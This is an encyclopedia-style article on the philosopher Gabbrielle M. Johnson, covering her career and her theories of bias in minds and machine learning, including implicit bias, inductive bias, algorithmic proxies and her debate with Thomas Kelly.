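# Gabbrielle M. Johnson, philosopher of mind, cognitive science and machine learning

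## Education, appointments and main publications

Gabbrielle M. Johnson is a philosopher at Claremont McKenna College, a liberal arts college in southern California. She works on the philosophy of psychology, and nearly all her publications are about what bias is, how it works in perception and in judgments about other people, and how it gets into machine learning software, which finds patterns in past data and uses them to make predictions.

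Johnson uses the word "bias" more broadly than in everyday speech, where it is a criticism. On her account, a bias is whatever regularly leads a mind or a program from incomplete evidence to one conclusion when others would have fitted as well, and it need not be bad. Much of her work applies this idea to computers. She has asked what makes a seemingly innocent fact, such as a zip code, stand in for race in a decision, and she has argued against the idea that algorithms could do without social and ethical values.

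### Ohio State and UCLA

Johnson received a BA in philosophy, with honours, from Ohio State University in 2011, according to her curriculum vitae of March 2026. She started in mathematics, switched to political science and then took a class with the philosopher Robert Kraut, according to *Interview with Gabbrielle Johnson* (Dixon, 2017), published in the newsletter of the philosophy department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Kraut taught that philosophical questions have right answers and that there are better and worse ways of looking for them. When he asked her in front of the class whether she was majoring in philosophy, she said no, and he replied, "You are now. Come see me." Her adviser at Ohio State, Ben Caplan, had done his graduate work at UCLA, and she went there next.

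She received her MA in March 2014 and her PhD in March 2019, both from UCLA. Sam Cumming and Gabe Greenberg, who both work on language and meaning, co-chaired her dissertation committee. The other members were Tyler Burge, known for his work on perception and mental representation; Josh Armstrong; and Susanna Siegel, a philosopher of perception from outside UCLA.

The dissertation, *Cognition and the Structure of Bias* (2019), begins with three evaluators who reject Mary, an applicant to graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T believes, and has argued in a series of books, that women are naturally worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles but finds that Mary just seems less suitable, for reasons she never states and that would not withstand questioning. Hal is a program trained on records of which admitted students went on to successful careers. Johnson argues that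 all three are cases of social bias, because each evaluator goes from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she does not suit a mathematics programme. They reach it in different ways. Mr. T has an explicit belief and Ms. O an automatic, unconscious association, while Hal may have neither, only patterns in how it organises its information that mirror patterns in how society is organised.

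Hal is the difficult case because the program may not contain a stereotype anywhere. The example also shows that Johnson began working on machines early. She gave a talk called "Algorithmic Bias" in March 2017, two years before she finished her degree.

### Why structure and not ethics

Implicit bias is, roughly, bias that a person does not acknowledge, and by 2017 it was a popular subject inside and outside universities. Most philosophers who wrote about it asked moral questions, such as whether people are to blame for biases they do not know they have. Johnson told Dixon that she came from a "hard-nosed philosophy of psychology approach" and cared more about what the mental states themselves are about and how they are structured. She also thought that the topic had become popular too fast, that people had taken it up without thinking it through, and that the public discussion was full of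 confusion.

Her main example was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed task in which people pair, for example, faces from two social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. Researchers infer an attitude from which pairings are faster. Early discussion of the test suggested that the hidden attitudes it measured could explain a good deal of open discrimination. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, later found that scores on such tests did not predict behaviour very robustly, and opinion turned against that view. Johnson thought that people had first made too much of implicit bias and then dismissed it too quickly, and that the right answer was probably "somewhere in the middle."

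She used a deliberately trivial example to explain what might have gone wrong. The head of a graphic design firm asks the employees to rate their feelings about broccoli on a scale, and the ratings are high. This doesn't show that the employees find broccoli tasty, because designers might rate it highly for its vivid colour and still hate eating it. If someone used the ratings to predict which employees will eat broccoli on a diet, the prediction would do badly, even though the employees honestly reported real attitudes. The ratings measured an attitude with one content (*pretty*), while the behaviour depended on attitudes with another (*tasty* or *healthy*). Many of the relevant meta-analyses, she said, had not controlled for such differences.

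This is a good point, because a weak correlation may mean either that a test measures nothing of interest or that it measures something real that has little to do with the behaviour the researchers chose. The point also applies beyond implicit attitudes, since the scale in the example is an ordinary questionnaire. But the example doesn't show which explanation is true of the IAT, and in the interview Johnson named no meta-analysis that had made the mistake. If she is right, test scores should predict behaviour noticeably better in studies where the content of the attitude closely matches the behaviour. If they don't, this defence of the test is much weaker. She saw her role as supplying the theory social psychologists could use to calibrate their tests, and left the design of the tests to them.

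### Appointments and teaching

After her doctorate, Johnson spent 2019–20 at New York University as Bersoff Faculty Fellow in the philosophy department, affiliated with the university's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness. She joined Claremont McKenna College as assistant professor in 2020 and became associate professor in 2026. The college's current faculty profile, *Gabbrielle Johnson, Ph.D*, gives her new rank. An older copy of the profile and the Helix Center's *Gabbrielle Johnson*, a short biography for a 2020 roundtable on ethics and AI, list her as assistant professor.

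In 2017 Johnson received UCLA's Distinguished Teaching Award, which goes to five teaching assistants across the university each year. She has also won Claremont McKenna's Glenn R. Huntoon Award for Superior Teaching, which goes to one faculty member each year (Claremont McKenna College, 2025). Her courses there include an advanced seminar on the nature of bias and an introduction to philosophy built around science and technology. When the introductory course moved online during the pandemic, she had students play the part of a search engine, as she recounted in Claremont McKenna College's *Poetic irony*. They listed the results they thought ideal for a query, then compared their lists with one another's and with Google's results.

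Johnson helped found UCLA's chapter of Minorities and Philosophy, which set up a scheme for graduate students to mentor undergraduates. She also helped start a programme of philosophy seminars for young people at the Los Angeles LGBT Center.

### Publications

The table lists her journal articles and book chapters without their subtitles. Journals often post an article online well before they print it, so an article can have two dates. For example, an earlier version of her curriculum vitae (Johnson 2024) gives 20 June 2020 as the online publication date of "Algorithmic Bias", while the printed volume is from 2021.

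| Year | Title | Venue | Question addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "The Structure of Bias" | *Mind* | What is a bias, and must it consist in a mental representation such as a stereotype? |
| 2020 | "The Psychology of Bias" | *An Introduction to Implicit Bias* (Routledge) | How should psychology get from data about people's behaviour to a theory of bias? |
| 2021 (online 2020) | "Algorithmic Bias" | *Synthese* | How are biases in machine learning related to biases in people? |
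| 2023 | "Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias" | *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of Mind*, vol. 3 | What can debates about unconscious perception teach us about unconscious bias? |
| 2023 | "Are Algorithms Value-Free?" | *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | Can a program draw conclusions from data without relying on values? |
| 2024 (online) | "The (Dis)Unity of Psychological (Social) Bias" | *Philosophical Psychology* | Do the states that psychologists call social biases have anything in common? |
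| 2024 | "Varieties of Bias" | *Philosophy Compass* | Can one category cover all the uses of "bias" in philosophy, cognitive science and AI? |
| 2025 (online) | "Bias, Norm, and Function" | *Philosophical Studies* | Is a bias a departure from a norm? |
| 2025 | "The Hard Proxy Problem" | *Philosophical Studies* | What makes one feature a proxy for another? |
| 2026 (planned) | "Uncanny Performance, Divergent Competence", with Gabe Dupre | *Communicating with AI* (Oxford University Press) | Do differences in bias stand in the way of communication between people and machines? |

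*Varieties of Bias* (2024) is her survey of the recent philosophical literature. "Bias, Norm, and Function" is part of a symposium on a book by Thomas Kelly, a Princeton philosopher and her main rival on the nature of bias. Kelly replied to her and two other critics in *In Defense of Bias*. Her chapter with Dupre is for Cappelen and Sterken's *Communicating with AI*. Her March 2026 curriculum vitae listed the chapter as forthcoming, and a bookseller listed the book for publication around 29 September 2026.

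Judging by the talks she lists, Johnson was working on all three of her main questions before *Mind* published "The Structure of Bias" in May 2020. She gave a talk against the view that biases are representations in May 2018, one on values in algorithms in August 2019 (under an earlier title, "Canons of Algorithmic Inference") and one on proxies in February 2020. The proxy paper took longest. She presented it at about twenty places over five years, to lawyers and cognitive scientists as well as philosophers, before it came out in 2025.

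As of March 2026, Johnson had an article, "What Bias Explains", under review and an unfinished book manuscript, *Bias in Balance: Achieving Fairness while Overcoming Uncertainty*. The National Endowment for the Humanities lists a $60,000 fellowship for the book in *Grant Awards and Offers, January 2025* (2025) and describes the book as proposing "a balanced theory of bias as a tool for overcoming uncertainty." Her recent talks include "Revisiting Bias: Friend or Foe" and "Are We Entitled to Our Biases?", and in spring 2026 she taught a seminar on epistemic entitlement, Burge's term for the kind of warrant a person can have for a belief without being able to state it. A good part of the book therefore seems likely to be about when a bias is justified.

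Johnson's work on immigration has so far appeared only in talks. Between early 2024 and August 2025 she gave "Precarious Accurate Predictions in Automated Immigration Decision-Making" at Princeton, in Tübingen and at a computer science workshop on ethical AI, among other places. At the University of Pittsburgh she gave it as a keynote for a meeting on the use of AI in prisons and punishment.

### Implicit bias, induction and learning from examples

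An implicit bias is a bias that affects how a person judges or treats others, although the person does not avow it. As Johnson told Claremont McKenna College in 2021, calling someone biased once meant that they openly affirmed a stereotype, and the best way to find out was to ask. Over about seventy years, people's answers to direct questions improved while the effects of racism remained obvious, so researchers looked for sources of discrimination that people could not or would not report. In 2017 she called implicit biases unconscious. The definition above is weaker, since it requires only that the person not avow the bias. It leaves open whether the person could notice the bias, and even whether there is any stored attitude to notice.

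Induction is any inference whose conclusion goes beyond the information in its premises. For example, someone who learns that every admitted student with top grades did well might expect the next one to do well too. Such inferences face the problem of underdetermination, which is that a finite body of evidence always fits more than one conclusion. If the successful students all had top grades and also all came from small colleges, the record fits the rules "top grades lead to success" and "small colleges lead to success" equally well, but the two rules give different predictions for an applicant with top grades from a large university. More records may rule out one of these rules, but others will always remain, so choosing a rule requires something besides the evidence.

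Machine learning programs of the kind Johnson discusses are in the same position. Programmers give the program a set of past cases, the training data. Each case consists of features, which are recorded facts such as grades, college or zip code, and a label, which is the outcome the program should learn to predict. The program predicts the label for each case and repeatedly adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error, until its predictions fit the labels well. Then it applies those settings to people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This is induction, and according to PhilArchive's abstract of "Are Algorithms Value-Free?", evidence therefore underdetermines the program's conclusions as well. Hal's records also show how students fared only "when accepted", so Hal has no outcomes to learn from for people in Mary's position, the applicants whom earlier evaluators turned away.

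## What a bias is: function, mental representation or broken norm

Mr. T, Ms. O and the admissions program Hal all reject Mary, and each rejection looks like bias against women. What the three have in common is less obvious. One answer is that each has a stored stereotype of women. Thomas Kelly would say that each breaks a norm about how to judge people. Johnson's answer is that something in each performs the same function, leading from "Mary is a woman" to "Mary is unsuitable", and that it doesn't matter what performs it.

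Johnson describes both her account and Kelly's as explications, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that suits some purpose, so it needn't match every use of the word. A single odd counterexample therefore doesn't refute either account, but failing to fit central cases or to explain anything would.

### Biases as mental representations

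Representationalism about bias is the view that to have a bias is to have a mental representation, such as a stereotype belief or an implicit attitude. It follows from the way psychologists explain other behaviour. In *The Psychology of Bias*, Johnson (2019) gives the example of a roommate who picks a restaurant because she believes it makes the best guacamole. If a mental state that represents the restaurant explains her choice, a mental state that represents women should explain why someone rates female applicants lower, even if that person sincerely says that women are just as capable as men.

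Defenders of this view disagree about what kind of state a bias is. Many psychologists think it is an association, like the one that brings pepper to mind when someone mentions salt. This explains why people's implicit attitudes can differ from what they profess. In a 1995 study by Russell Fazio and colleagues, people with a stronger motive to avoid prejudice reported less preference for white people when asked directly, but their motivation made no difference to their scores on a timed indirect test.

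Other philosophers think the state is closer to an unconscious belief. Eric Mandelbaum, in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, points to evidence that reasoning can change implicit attitudes. This is a problem for associationists, because a good argument that salt has nothing to do with pepper would not stop the thought of salt from calling up the thought of pepper. Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *Biased by our Imaginings*, argues that the states are unconscious imaginings, and Nanay, in *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, argues that they are mental images.

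Johnson argued in "The Structure of Bias" (2020) that all such theories leave out a possibility. *Unconscious Perception and Unconscious Bias* (2023) restates the central example. A man, E, dislikes his colleague Jan, and explains that Jan is elderly and that he dislikes elderly people. Johnson separates the bias-input (E's belief that Jan is elderly) from the bias-output (his dislike of Jan), and calls whatever leads from one to the other the bias-construct. The bias-construct is the bias proper, because it explains why E will react the same way to the next elderly person he meets.

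E's construct includes a belief that he can state. But a mind could also go straight from thinking of someone as elderly to disliking them, with no general belief about elderly people in between. Johnson calls this a truly implicit bias. Most people follow the rules of elementary logic in this way. They go from "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" to "the match is off" without consulting a belief about the rule. Some steps have to work like this, because if every step needed a belief to license it, using that belief would need a further belief, and so on without end.

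A bias can also be a pattern across many thoughts, none of which is about that pattern. Johnson borrows Daniel Dennett's example of a chess player who thinks about every move but is still surprised when an opponent complains that the player always brings the queen out early.

If such biases are possible, a representationalist would find no stereotype in the person's mind and would have to conclude that the person had no bias, even if the person treated elderly people exactly as E does. That conclusion is hard to accept. The representationalist can reply that anyone who always makes this step thereby believes the stereotype, whether or not the mind has a separate state for it. But a belief in this loose sense is just a reliable transition from one thought to another, which is nearly Johnson's definition of a bias.

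Mandelbaum's evidence poses a more serious challenge. If arguments can shift a bias, it is probably something like a belief, and Johnson can accept this for the biases in those studies. They disagree about how far the result generalises. Mandelbaum assumes, as a stated idealisation, that implicit bias is a single phenomenon, while Johnson thinks different mechanisms can serve the same function. Her argument shows only that truly implicit biases are possible, and psychologists would have to find out how many human biases are of this kind.

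The distinction between construct and output also bears on whether people are aware of their biases. In experiments that Adam Hahn and Bertram Gawronski published in 2019, people could predict their results on the Implicit Association Test before they took it, sometimes after being told merely to attend to their gut feelings. Johnson doubts that this shows awareness of the bias. People who expect bad news may rather admit to too much bias than too little, and because most people score as biased, their predictions will often look accurate. She calls this the conscious criterion problem. A gut feeling is also a bias-output, and someone can notice it without noticing what produced it. If a mere network of associations produced it, she argues, there is no representational content for anyone to be unaware of. She calls this the content attribution problem. She models both problems on a similar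 debate about unconscious perception.

### One function, different mechanisms

Johnson calls her view the functional account because it defines a bias by its role in getting from incomplete evidence to a conclusion. *The (Dis)unity of psychological (social) bias* (Johnson, 2024) adds two conditions for social bias. The input must place someone in a social group, and the output must attribute to that person a trait stereotypical of the group.

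All three evaluators fit this description. Mr. T relies on his explicit belief about women, and Ms. O relies on an automatic association. The program, which Johnson renamed MatGPT in "Varieties of Bias", measures how similar new applicants are to the students in its training data. Most of the successful students are men, so the program rates a woman as less similar to them. Nobody gave the program a rule about women, and the same method would have found different patterns in different records.

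Philosophers call such a kind multiply realisable. Clocks are another example, since they can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. One has to ignore the parts to see what clocks have in common, but anyone repairing a clock needs to know which parts it has. Johnson thinks both points hold for biases.

Her account still requires representations as both inputs and outputs, so it covers fewer cases than it may seem to. Jessie Munton, who analyses prejudice in terms of what stands out to people, describes a man named Mark who scrolls through an index of philosophy papers and selects only those by men, without processing the authors' gender. Johnson replies that Mark might be looking only at citation counts, which could be lower for women because of discrimination. She thinks he would then not obviously have a bias against women. A real bias against a group should also affect people whom the biased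 person mistakes for members of it. This condition is harder to apply to a program that has no record of anyone's gender, only data that can act as a proxy for it.

### Why induction needs bias

The functional account owes much to the philosopher Louise Antony, who regards underdetermination as the greatest difficulty for any finite mind trying to learn about the world. She and Johnson think of biases as assumptions that do not come from the evidence and that reduce the possible conclusions to a manageable number.

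Johnson's main illustration comes from vision. When two shaded circles appear side by side on a page, the left one lighter at the top and the right one lighter at the bottom, most people see a bump on the left and a dent on the right. The light reaching the eye fits this interpretation, but it also fits a dent on the left and a bump on the right, lit from below, or two flat patches of ink. The visual system settles on one interpretation because it works as if light came from above.

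On a printed page the result is an illusion, because the circles are flat. Elsewhere the assumption usually leads to the right answer, because sunlight comes from overhead. Johnson suggests that a deep-sea creature used to light from below would see the bumps and dents the other way round. Without the assumption, people could not infer anything about depth from the shading, so removing it would not give them a more objective view of the circles.

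Computer scientists had already made a similar point about learning programs. In 1980 Tom Mitchell argued that a program needs what he called inductive biases, assumptions that let it generalize from the cases it has been given to new ones. Suppose a program has three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. There are eight possible kinds of applicant, and 256 possible rules for sorting them into suitable and unsuitable. Once the program has been given the answers for five of the eight kinds, eight rules still fit the data. For each of the three remaining kinds, four of these rules give "suitable" and four give "unsuitable", so the program has learned nothing about them. An inductive bias could limit the program to rules that depend on a single fact. It would then start with only six rules, and two well-chosen cases could be enough to pick out one.

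Johnson calls Mitchell's idea perhaps the closest historical analogue of her own. It strongly supports the claim that learning requires some bias, but it doesn't support any particular bias, so Mr. T can't defend himself by saying that everyone has to assume something. The shared word "bias" doesn't prove much either, since Mitchell could have called his assumptions "preferences" without changing the arithmetic.

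### Kelly's alternative: biases as broken norms

In his 2022 book *Bias*, Kelly defends the norm-theoretic account, on which a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A referee who regularly favours one team departs from a norm of impartiality. Evaluators who ignore Mary's excellent grades because she is a woman depart from the norm of following the evidence, and perhaps also from the norm of treating people with respect.

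This explains why "biased" is normally a criticism, and why people disagree so much about who is biased, since they often disagree about which norms are right. It also explains the bias blind spot, the tendency of people to think themselves less biased than others. People check their own thinking against norms they already accept and find nothing wrong with it. Then they apply the same norms to others, who may not share them. Johnson can explain why people miss their own biases, because a bias-construct is often inaccessible to the person who has it. It is less clear how her account would explain why they find bias so readily in their opponents.

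Johnson gives two kinds of counterexample. Someone who always pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" departs systematically from a standard of correctness, but nobody would call this a bias. The assumption that light comes from above is a bias, but it seems to break no genuine norm.

If the "Gödel" example counts against Kelly, it may count against Johnson as well. An English speaker can't work out from the spelling how to say the name, and one who says "girdle" may be relying on a habit from English to decide. That is close to a bias in Johnson's own sense.

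According to the review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kelly answers the problem of good biases by distinguishing a pejorative sense of "bias" from an innocuous one. A coin that lands heads too often departs from the standard set by fair coins, but nobody blames it. To explain what good and bad biases share, Kelly appeals to a supposed norm of symmetry, that one should treat like cases alike. He thinks this norm is sometimes mistaken, as in the case of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The donkey ought to treat like cases differently. If it always went left, it would be biased in the innocuous sense and better off for it.

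Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that distinguishing the two senses of "bias" does not save Kelly's account from counterexamples. Kelly, in his reply, takes Berker to suggest that all non-evaluative uses of "bias" are misuses, and resists the suggestion. If they were all misuses, Johnson's neutral use of the word would be one too, although her concept could still survive as an explication.

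### Is the functional account too broad?

Johnson reads the donkey's problem as another case of underdetermination, because the features of the bales do not settle which to choose. She concludes that the two accounts complete each other, since hers explains what biases do and Kelly's helps explain which of them are bad. Kelly disagrees in *In Defense of Bias*, his reply in the *Philosophical Studies* symposium that included her "Bias, Norm, and Function". He argues that many paradigm cases of bias are not best understood as involving underdetermination at all.

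He had already raised a version of this worry with her about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever supports one's existing opinion. A manager who has decided that an employee is lazy, for example, might explain away ten good reports in a row. The evidence favours the employee, and the manager's fault is to disregard it. Johnson replies in a note that the tendency may have evolved from capacities for dealing with real underdetermination, even if a particular instance involves none. She admits that it would be hard to say which problem a given bias evolved to solve.

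This reply is weak because it makes the definition depend on an evolutionary history that nobody has worked out. The word "underdetermined" is also ambiguous. It could mean only that the evidence does not logically rule out other conclusions, in which case the manager's judgment and a careful doctor's diagnosis are both biased. Or it could mean that the evidence supports several conclusions equally well, in which case neither is. Johnson's formulations support both readings, but her slogan that bias exists wherever induction does commits her to the first, which makes every doctor, scientist and juror biased whenever they reason inductively.

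The functional account, then, is too broad to capture the everyday meaning of "bias". Johnson would say it was never meant to, but some philosophers also doubt that it picks out a single scientific kind. Muhammad Ali Khalidi and Joshua Mugg, who discuss biases in human reasoning, argue that even a neutral notion of bias probably fails as a cognitive kind, because no common causal process underlies the cases. Johnson answers that bias is a kind because of its role in explanations, and that not all explanations are causal.

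A rival view avoids this breadth by starting from unfairness. In *Implicit Bias as Unintentional Discrimination*, Asma discusses an experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) in which people chose a police chief. Some chose between a streetwise Michael and a formally educated Michelle, and others chose with the qualifications swapped. Many let gender affect their choice but maintained that they had been objective. Asma counts this as discrimination because gender was irrelevant to their aim of finding the best chief, and one can establish that without knowing anything about their inner states. Like Johnson, Asma allows for many different mechanisms, but her account covers only unfair treatment, so it excludes the visual system's assumption about light.

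Asma and Kelly offer a more direct way to judge whether the evaluators wronged Mary, whereas Johnson's account needs a separate theory of bad biases to do so. Any advantage her account has must come from what it reveals about how biases work and how to change them.

### The same bias in perception and in thought

Johnson discusses this question using the example of a bias that men are dangerous. In thought, this bias may rest on essentialism, the assumption that members of a group share a hidden nature that causes their visible traits. People think of tigers this way, and children seem to apply the idea to gender from an early age. In a 2009 study, Marianne Taylor and colleagues told children aged five to ten about a baby boy raised on an island with only girls and women, or a baby girl raised with only boys and men. The children still tended to predict the baby's later interests from its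 sex.

In perception, the same bias could rest on statistics alone. If someone has mostly seen weapons in the hands of men, an ambiguous object in a man's hand may look like a weapon. The example is partly hypothetical. Johnson acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that perception associates men with danger, although related studies make it plausible.

Johnson thinks the two versions call for different criticism. Antony's test for a bad bias is to identify the marker (being a man) and the target (being dangerous), check whether they go together, and then find out why. If they do go together because of past injustice, Antony sees nothing wrong with the bias as a way of forming beliefs and thinks people should change society instead. Johnson agrees up to a point for perception, which mainly tracks regularities, although she notes that Munton's theory requires more even there. For thought,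 she argues, the test is too lenient. Suppose women do apologise more often than men. Someone who attributes this to female biology makes a mistake that someone who attributes it to social pressure does not, even though both make the same predictions.

The remedies also differ. Johnson expects perceptual biases to respond to many counterexamples, such as pictures of female philosophers, and she cites evidence that training can change the assumption that light comes from above, even in adults. Someone who believes in a hidden essence can dismiss counterexamples as exceptions, so she recommends challenging the assumption itself, for instance by explaining how people's position in society produces the traits in question. Ny Vasil and Tania Lombrozo have studied this approach. Johnson also suggests avoiding nouns that make a group sound like a natural type.

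Johnson adds that no method has fully removed anyone's biases, as her view predicts, because a treatment for one version of a bias can leave the other intact. This only weakly supports her view, since we would expect the same result if society kept teaching people the same stereotypes. A better test would give some people counterexamples and others social explanations, then measure both what they see and what they infer. If Johnson is right, each treatment should mainly affect its own level, at least at first. The difference might fade with time because, as she points out, reasoning influences attention and memory, which eventually affect perception.

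## Algorithmic bias and what makes a feature a proxy

Programmers who try to remove a bias from software have much the same trouble as psychologists who try to remove one from a person, because the software or the person can reach the same conclusion in another way. If programmers hide applicants' race from a program, for example, it may use zip codes to similar effect. Johnson called this the proxy problem in "Algorithmic Bias", published online in 2020. In her 2025 paper "The Hard Proxy Problem", she asks what makes a zip code a proxy for race.

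Johnson discussed several biased systems in 2020. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to, and shut it down 16 hours later after it had posted praise of Hitler. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues reported that software that had learned word associations from 840 billion words of web text linked women's names with family more than with careers, and typically African American names with unpleasant words, much as people do on tests of implicit bias. In 1988 an inquiry found that a screening program at St George's, a London medical school, unfairly rejected women and applicants with non-European names.

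The bias in the St George's program was simple to explain because its author had modelled it on the admissions staff's choices. Johnson wanted to explain cases like the word software, where nobody had put in a view about women or African Americans. These systems were far simpler than current language models, so their biases aren't evidence of how biased those models are.

### A stereotype that nobody wrote

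Johnson explains the process with k-nearest neighbours, one of the simplest learning methods, using the task of telling skis from snowboards. A programmer records the length and width of many skis and snowboards, labels each one, and has the program plot them as points on a graph. The skis cluster where objects are long and narrow, and the snowboards where they are short and wide. The program then plots each new object, measures its straight-line distance to the labelled points, and gives it the most common label among the k closest. In her example k is 5, and the five closest points are one ski and four snowboards, so the program classifies the new object as a snowboard.

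She then uses the same method to predict from age alone whether someone is good or bad with computers. The graph becomes a line, with most of the people who are good with computers at the young end and most of those who are bad with them at the old end. Suppose a new person is 78, and four of the five people closest in age are labeled "bad with computers". The program gives the new person that label too. It will do the same for most people of that age, as if it followed the rule "elderly people are bad with computers".

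But the code contains no such rule, only instructions for measuring distances and counting votes. The bias is truly implicit in Johnson's sense, because the code has no stereotype to find and delete. She suggests that people could work in the same way, by comparing an elderly colleague with others they have met.

Real programs are much more complicated, and Johnson thinks large neural networks are even less likely to contain a stereotype as an explicit rule. That is plausible, but a network without the rule "elderly people are bad with computers" may still form an internal state that tracks who is elderly.

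The seriousness of the problem depends on how the data came to look like this. The programmer might have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching residents of a care home to use social media. The sample would then include unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. Or the sample might be fair, but a prejudiced labeller might have marked competent old people as bad with computers. Better data would solve both problems.

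A careful random sample would not help if old people really are worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them. The sample would show the pattern, and the program would learn it. Johnson thinks that many real cases of algorithmic bias are like this, and she doubts that unproblematic data about people exist. She compares such a program to a robot that has to assume that light comes from above to get through an obstacle course. A program that predicts outcomes in an unjust society will likewise pick up assumptions that fit the injustice, which is why it can be both accurate and biased. The comparison leaves out the effects of acting on those assumptions. A bank that refuses loans to a poor neighbourhood helps to keep it poor, whereas the robot's assumption does not affect where the light comes from.

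### Why hiding the sensitive feature fails

Removing age from the data may change little. Johnson shows why by replacing it with a measure of how much each person trusts Fox News, whose median viewer was 65 according to a 2016 report. She assumes for simplicity that trust in the channel rises with age. The people who trust it most will then be mostly old and mostly bad with computers, so the program will give roughly the same answers as before. A person could also reason from "Jan really trusts Fox News" to "Jan is bad with computers" without thinking about Jan's age, and would still treat elderly people as bad with computers.

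Banks can use proxies without noticing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank that trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no information about skin colour. The system learns to predict defaults from postcodes. The paper quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who call the cause "redundant encodings", meaning that other data also reveal who belongs to a protected group. If the bank forbade postcodes, the system would use the next best predictor. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies from complex ones, in which a set of features together is linked to the protected group.

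Removing proxies can also make decisions worse. Johnson's example is a philosophy department that anonymises job applications and relies on publication records. Women wrote about 14–16% of the papers in a study of philosophy journals, but made up about 25% of philosophy faculty. If the two figures are comparable, the average woman on a faculty published about half as much in those journals as the average man. Counting publications therefore puts women at a disadvantage, whatever the reason for the gap. But a department that ignores publications gives up what seems to be reasonable evidence of philosophical ability, and other criteria may disadvantage women too. Barocas and Selbst saw a similar conflict in data mining. They thought the only way to ensure that decisions didn't systematically disadvantage protected groups was to accept less accuracy overall.

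Johnson adds that past injustice has also shaped what counts as accurate. If "a good candidate" means someone who will get tenure, a program that predicts tenure perfectly will reproduce whatever is unfair about tenure decisions. When a department drops a proxy, then, some of the accuracy it loses is only agreement with earlier committees, which may not be worth much. This makes the dilemma less severe for hiring than it first looks. The argument helps less with loans, because whether a borrower repaid is a fact rather than a committee's opinion, even if past injustice left the borrower with less money.

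As an alternative to deleting a feature, *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes a method for measuring how strongly the feature is related to group membership and reducing that relationship. Johnson also considers adding examples that go against the stereotype. A program that learned from past presidential candidates would reject anyone who dresses in a feminine way, but enough successful candidates who dress that way would make clothing useless as a predictor. She admits that one can't simply advise people to elect more women, since the bias is part of what prevents it. She agrees with a referee that it may be better to let a program use race openly to counteract the proxies, but leaves the details for later work.

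All of these methods require someone to decide how far a program should depart from the patterns in its data, and in whose favour. Johnson concludes that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution. This conclusion still allows that a technical method can help once people have made that decision.

### Three answers to the hard proxy problem

In 2020 Johnson accepted, as a first approximation, that a proxy is any feature that correlates with another. By this definition, proxies are very common. For example, a program that recognises dogs in photographs uses pixel values as a proxy for shape, and shape as a proxy for being a dog. But many features correlate at least slightly with race or sex, so we can't use correlation alone to identify which decisions are in effect decisions about race or sex. This is the hard proxy problem, and we need to solve it before we can say whether a program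 has stopped using proxies.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, compares the main accounts of what makes a feature a proxy in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (October 2025 draft). One of them, from a 2020 article by Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, is statistical. On this account, a feature is a proxy for a protected trait if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with that trait. The test is whether the feature still predicts the outcome among people who are alike in that trait.

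Hellman applies the test to a life insurer in an imagined case where the law forbids the use of genetic information. The insurer's program considers whether a customer belongs to a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease. Among people with the same genetic risk, membership presumably doesn't help to predict future claims, so the test counts it as a proxy, which seems right. The test gives a less plausible answer about a bank whose program uses zip codes and, as a result, turns away disproportionate numbers of Black and Latino borrowers. Zip codes also reflect wealth and income, so they would help to predict repayment even among borrowers of the same race, and the test therefore doesn't count them as a proxy for race.

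The test in American constitutional law is instead the decision-maker's intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, at a time when 97.7% of veterans were men. The Court would treat this as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, and not merely in spite of it. By this standard, the zip code or the Facebook group is a proxy only if someone chose it to exclude the protected group. Machine learning would then involve almost no proxies, because programs find useful features without anyone choosing them for that reason.

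In a 2024 abstract of *The Hard Proxy Problem*, Johnson rejects theories of proxies based on intentions as too intellectual and those based on correlation as too deflationary. Her subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", plays on two meanings of "intentional". In everyday English, something is intentional if a person does it on purpose. Philosophers also call a thought intentional because it is *about* something, as a belief might be about Paris. Johnson claims that a proxy is about the protected group even if nobody uses it on purpose.

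Johnson extends anti-individualism to programs to explain how a zip code could be about race when the program has no information about race. According to this view, which is associated with Burge, a member of her dissertation committee, what a mental state is about depends partly on the surroundings in which it arose, so one can't always tell by looking only inside the head. In 2021, according to York University's announcement of a talk on the proxy problem, she held that proxies represent sensitive features when and only when they constitutively depend on discriminatory practices against marginalised groups.

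The published condition, in the wording that Hellman quotes, is more specific. A feature is a proxy for a protected class when the decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does "in virtue of a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination" against members of that class. For zip codes, the chain could begin with lenders and officials who kept Black families out of some neighbourhoods and refused to lend in others, which left some neighbourhoods segregated and poor. If a bank later turns down people who live there because a program has linked their zip codes to default, the zip code is a proxy for race whatever the bank intended, even though part of its predictive power comes from income.

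The Facebook group is a problem for Johnson's account. As Hellman points out, people with a genetic disease would probably seek each other's company even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. No act of discrimination explains why membership picks out the people it does, so membership is probably not a proxy on Johnson's account.

| Account | A feature is a proxy when | Zip code, for race | Facebook group, for genetic risk |
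|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | it predicts the outcome only through its correlation with the protected trait | No | Yes |
| Intention-based (US constitutional law) | someone chose it because of that correlation | Only if chosen for that reason | Only if chosen for that reason |
| Explanatory (Johnson) | acts of discrimination explain why it picks out the people it does | Yes | Probably not |

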